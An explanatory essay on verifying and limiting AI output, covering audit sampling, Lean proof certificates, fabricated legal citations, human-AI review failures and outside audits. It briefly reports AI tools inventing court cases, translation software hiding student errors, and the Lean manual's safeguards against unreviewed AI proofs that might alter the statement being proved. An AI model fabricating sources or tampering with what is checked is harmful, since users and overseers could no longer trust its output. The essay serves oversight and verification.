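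### Which judge to choose at the same accuracy

When a user can check the answer to a single question, a person and an AI system with equal error rates are about equally useful. If a car buyer will have a mechanic inspect the car anyway, it hardly matters whether a friend or a chatbot first suspected that the car had been in a crash.

For an agency that decides thousands of claims, AI has the advantage of being easier to test and repair, provided that the agency controls which version it runs and keeps testing it. People have the advantage that they can be held responsible, but only if the caseworker actually makes the decision. If she approves whatever the system recommends, the agency gets all of the system's faults and gains little from being able to hold her responsible. People are probably also harder to manipulate, because what fools one caseworker may not fool the next. Mistakes aren't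 clearly easier to notice in one than in the other, since fluent people and fluent chatbots both mislead.

Whether the judges' errors are independent depends on how the agency uses its judges. A thousand caseworkers who all follow one bad manual can make errors as uniform as a single model's, while a caseworker and a model may well misjudge different claims. Suppose each wrongly refuses 20% of the people who are entitled to the benefit and wrongly accepts 20% of those who aren't, and their errors are independent. If the agency refused a claim only when both judges rejected it, it would wrongly refuse 4% of entitled claimants, but it would also pay 36% of the people who weren't entitled. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave someone without money she is owed than to pay someone who isn't owed it.

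## How to check and limit AI answers in practice

People can rely on AI without trusting it if they follow a routine that limits the harm from its mistakes. The same six steps work for one person using a chatbot or an agency handling thousands of claims.

1. Sort tasks by how much a wrong answer would cost and how much it would cost to find out that it is wrong. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening. A wrong drug dose can kill someone, but a pharmacist can check it in a minute.
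2. Measure the error rate on your own cases, using the version of the model and the instructions you will actually use. Published error rates depend too much on the questions and the marking to replace this.
3. Choose a check that doesn't share the model's weaknesses, such as an official register, a calculation or a physical inspection.
4. Name one person who answers for the result, and give her the time and authority to reject it.
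5. Keep records of each question and answer, the model version, what the reviewer changed, and what later proved to be right.
6. Decide in advance what would make you stop using the model, and who can order it.

First, if a mistake would be grave and nobody could catch it in time, the model can make suggestions but shouldn't make the decision.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a company uses a model to read suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts to pay. The model gets 5% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $1,000. A clerk who compares the entry with the original order catches 80% of the mistakes, at a cost of $15 per invoice. On average, checking an invoice saves

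0.05 × 0.80 × $1,000 = $40

for each $15 spent. If the model got only 1% wrong, the same check would save $8 and still cost $15. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.9%.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. If the clerk wrongly queried 10% of the correct entries and each query cost $20 to resolve, the check would cost about $2 more per invoice. The calculation also treats every mistake as a loss the company can absorb. A payment that could bankrupt the company is worth checking at almost any error rate.

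An average error rate can also hide cases worth checking. For example, the model might get 6% of handwritten invoices wrong but make few mistakes on the rest. If a tenth of all invoices are handwritten, the overall error rate could still be 1%, but checking a handwritten invoice would save $48 on average.

If the company can't identify a risky group, it is better off auditing a random sample. With 10,000 invoices a month and a 1% error rate, checking everything would cost $150,000 and save $80,000. Auditing 300 would cost $4,500. The audit would prevent few losses directly, but it would show whether the error rate had risen.

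If the auditors find no errors in 300 randomly chosen invoices, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. For a sample with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases.

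The result holds only if the sample is random and the auditors find every error in it. If they miss a fifth of errors, they need about 375 cases in which they find no errors to support the same conclusion.

The company can use the same audit to decide when to suspend automatic payments. Suppose it does so whenever the monthly sample contains seven or more errors. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, it would suspend payments unnecessarily in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 3%, it would suspend them after the first audit about four times in five, and at 5% it almost certainly would. It should also suspend payments and test again when the developer changes the model or a new kind of invoice arrives.

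### Where checking is much easier than finding

A mathematical proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write proofs as very small steps, and a program called a kernel checks each step mechanically. How persuasive an argument sounds doesn't affect the result, so fluent mistakes, which easily fool people, are no more likely to pass than other mistakes.

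In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture says that waves can focus extremely sharply only for brief moments. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The model produced the proof on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts a form of raw research data, which outside experts still have to turn into something people understand.

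Checking a long proof by hand can take many years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified only in November 2026. Published proofs also contain mistakes that human referees missed. While translating one enormous theorem into Lean, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable.

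A different kind of check settled a question about cryptography. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for digital signatures. Each came from a "seed", an apparently arbitrary number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people therefore suspected that the NSA had picked seeds that gave it a secret way in. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, which was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

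Anthropic's researchers and Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator. Someone had started the generator from the computer's clock time and tried its output until a suitable curve appeared. Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking it by writing his own program to follow the same steps. With the clock at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, for example, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the widely used curve P-256.

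A wrong recipe would almost certainly have failed this test. A seed is 160 bits long, so there are about 10^48 possible seeds. Trying every second of 1997 and 1998, with 6,000 candidates for each, gives fewer than 10^12 guesses, so the chance of matching a particular seed by luck is less than one in 10^36. The recipe reproduced the seeds of all five main curves.

Valsorda also calculated that the answer rules out the best-known proposal for hiding a weakness, which would have needed about 10^21 options. Even if the NSA had chosen the most convenient second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion. The check was nearly conclusive about where the seeds came from, but it didn't explain why NIST published only about half of the valid seeds that the recipe produces.

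### What a proof checker does not check

Lean can show that someone has proved a formal statement, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that it can't show whether the statement is the intended one. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that some number is larger than every term of an infinite sequence. A careless translation might state that for every term there is some larger number, which is true of any sequence because adding 1 to a term gives a larger number. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the proof wouldn't settle the mathematician's question.

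In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested ways to catch such mistranslations. Checking that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of them, and asking an AI judge caught 63.3%. Their own method takes what follows from the formal statement and what would be enough to prove it, and compares both with what the original implies. In the example, the original implies that the sequence can't grow without limit, but the mistranslation doesn't. This method caught 89.6% of mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3% of faithful translations.

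Having the AI check itself may not be enough. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own checks. The AI kept failing to complete the proofs and suggested increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were wrong. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

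Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is usually much less work than reading the proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the proof's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. But somebody still has to read those nine lines and confirm that they state the right problem. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, and Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)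 reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day.

A certificate may also cover less than the papers published with it. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres. The Lean proof establishes that at least one space is equivalent to the standard sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the papers make further claims, such as that infinitely many such spaces exist. Mathematicians have to check those claims separately.

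The written proof and the Lean proof can even be different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations that describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes it, whatever the written version contains. But anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written argument can't assume Lean has checked it.

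Translation software can also hide the mistakes it is supposed to reveal. Experts judged that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students with proofs, had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the software had corrected a small slip that would have stopped the code from running, such as a missing operation on a matrix. The student would then see Lean accept a step that she had got wrong.

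The Lean manual treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends strict precautions where the stakes are high. Someone the user trusts writes the statement to be proved in a separate file, and the AI supplies only the proof. A tool called comparator then confirms that the AI hasn't altered the statement, and several independently written kernels check the proof. The main remaining risk is that the trusted person wrote the wrong statement.

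Even a correct certificate for the right statement doesn't explain why the statement is true. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. A day after the proof's release, apparently no human had understood it, though a researcher who only needs the theorem can still use it.

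### Citations in court documents

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents can check part of the answer almost mechanically. Looking up a citation in a legal database takes a minute or two and shows whether the case exists. Comparing a quotation with the judgment takes a little longer. A real case with a misleading summary can pass both checks, so deciding whether the case supports the lawyer's argument requires reading it with some legal knowledge.

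Many lawyers haven't even checked that the cases their AI tools cite exist. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database by Damien Charlotin that listed 2,292 court cases with fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026, from more than 40 countries. A California appeals court fined an attorney $5,000 for citing a case that doesn't exist. In Wyoming, a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool were found to be fictitious. Like Full Fact's list of chatbot mistakes, the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

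In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule for filings prepared with generative AI. A human would have to review the document and verify its authorities, quotations and citations before filing it. The rule suits the problem because the check takes little effort and the person who does it can face sanctions. It can't ensure that the reviewer thinks carefully about whether a case supports the argument.

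Software such as Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore can help check a claim against a source document. It splits the claim into parts and asks AI models from different companies whether the document supports each one. It starts from even odds, moves them up or down with each answer, and limits how far any single answer can move them. It counts evidence from the same origin only once and accepts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. It stores every answer, so a reviewer can see which part of the claim failed.

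Two cheap models check every claim against its source, and a slower, more expensive model also checks the claim unless both are confident that the source supports it. The cheap models decided a fifth of the test claims on their own and were correct on 98.7% of those.

Overall, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. If a law firm ran 1,000 claims through it and 50 were unsupported, at those rates it would catch 39, miss 11, and wrongly flag about 172 of the 950 supported claims. A lawyer who checked only the 211 flagged claims would do about a fifth of the work of checking them all, and would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 5% to about 1%, assuming she judged every flag correctly.

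These figures might not hold for court documents, which the benchmark didn't include. The benchmark's nearest match to them is probably a set of long news articles with summaries that were mostly right but sometimes had one wrong detail. GauntletScore did better on this set than any published competitor, but it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims. The test also supplied the source each time and switched off the system's search tools, so it doesn't show how well GauntletScore would detect an invented court case. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the system, released its predictions, which lets others verify the score. Nobody else can rerun the test, though, because the software is closed.

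A law firm could learn more by testing the system on 300 passages from its own old briefs, provided they contained enough known mistakes. The firm should still look up every citation in a database, since that check doesn't depend on a language model.

### Moral advice, where no checker exists

No database or proof checker can show that a moral decision is right, but people can divide the work with a model so that a person always makes the final decision.

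Suppose the manager of a housing charity has to choose between two applicants for one vacant ground-floor flat. One is a family who have waited four years in a damp third-floor flat and whose daughter has asthma. The other is a man who lost a leg last month and can't climb the stairs to his home.

She first writes down her own view, that the man should have the flat. She then gives a chatbot the facts, without names or her opinion, and asks for the considerations on each side and the best objection to each choice, but not for a verdict. The reply includes the fact that the charity told the family they were next in line. It also includes a question she hadn't looked into, whether either applicant has another way out. She phones the council and learns that it can install a lift in the man's building, but not for five months.

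A change in point of view can alter a model's moral verdict, so she starts a new conversation and describes the case from the family's side. This time the chatbot's answer blames the damp partly on the charity because it owns the building and hasn't repaired it, a point that she or any chatbot could have missed.

The manager gives the man the flat and orders the repair within six weeks. In a letter to both applicants, she explains that he can't leave his home at all, and that repairing the damp should ease the girl's asthma, which she understands to be mild. She adds that she used a chatbot to look for points to consider, and that either applicant can appeal within 14 days to three trustees who had no part in the decision. If someone appeals, the trustees will read the file and form their own views before they see her reasons.

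The family appeals and sends a doctor's letter. The girl has been in hospital twice this winter. The appeal was easy to write because the manager's letter stated the assumption that turned out to be false. The trustees might reverse the manager's decision, or keep it and pay for the family to stay elsewhere until the repair is done.

This procedure protects the applicants against oversights and factual mistakes, and gives them someone who must answer for the choice. It can't protect them against a prejudice that the manager, the trustees and the model all share. The manager might also abandon a sound decision because of a fluent objection, although her first note would show that she had changed her mind. The appeal helps only people who use it, and a family that reads little English or is too tired to argue with its landlord may accept a bad decision without appealing.

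The charity can still record how often an appeal raises a point that both the chatbot and the manager missed, and it can stop using the chatbot if the chatbot's lists rarely add anything. It shouldn't treat a small number of appeals as proof that its decisions are fair.

### How checks fail

A human reviewer may approve answers without reading them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to review a medical claim. Cigna disputed the report.

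Even conscientious reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the ones that remain.

An organisation can measure this by planting mistakes. Airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage to see whether staff notice them. If the invoice company planted 50 wrong entries and its clerks caught only 10, the check would catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. At a 5% error rate, it would save $10 for each $15 spent, so the company would do better to give the clerks fewer invoices and more time for each.

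A second AI system doesn't get tired, but it may share the first one's mistakes. If two models each catch 80% of false claims, and their errors are as correlated as those Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, the second would catch only about half of the false claims that the first accepted. The planted mistakes should therefore include real ones that the first model made, since the second model may spot invented ones more easily.

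People can also add errors to correct answers, so a person and an AI system together often do worse than the better of the two alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found such losses mostly in tasks that required a decision. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

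The difference between those examples fits a wider pattern. Combining a person's judgment with an AI's tended to help when the person was the better judge, perhaps because such people can tell when to ignore the AI. The experiments are old, and newer models are better than people at more tasks, so people could more often make an AI's answers worse by correcting them.

Later studies suggest that the problem persisted with chatbots. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong. Three chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used search engines or whatever else they normally would. Users often left out important details or didn't take up a correct suggestion, which testing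 the chatbots alone would not have revealed.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in about 28% of patients before AI was introduced, but only 22% afterwards. They weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so something else could have caused part of the drop.

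Records can show whether a reviewer's corrections help. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the two cheaper models together overruled the more expensive one on 175 claims, and were right on 144 of them. An organisation can keep the same count for its staff. If a caseworker is right in only 40 of the 100 cases where she overrules the model on a yes-or-no question, her changes are making the decisions worse. The organisation could then let her overrule the model only when she has information it lacks, or ask a colleague to confirm each change.

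### Outside audits

Most users can test a model on their own cases, but they can't see how its developer trained it, who can alter it, or whether anyone inside the company ignored a warning. They depend on auditors with access to the developer's records and staff to check these things.

Some of this access may come soon in the United States. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

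Under these deadlines, companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. They will also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that has long been used in accounting and has sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years while earning large consulting fees from it. An AI auditor's report would be more useful if the auditor could publish it without the company's permission, and if it listed what the company had refused to show.

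An audit of internal controls also differs from a test of accuracy. Auditors might establish that a developer investigates complaints and records every change to a model. Both practices would help the invoice company, which could find out when a new version arrived and test it again. But the auditors wouldn't know how often that version misreads a handwritten invoice, so the company would still have to check its own sample of 300.
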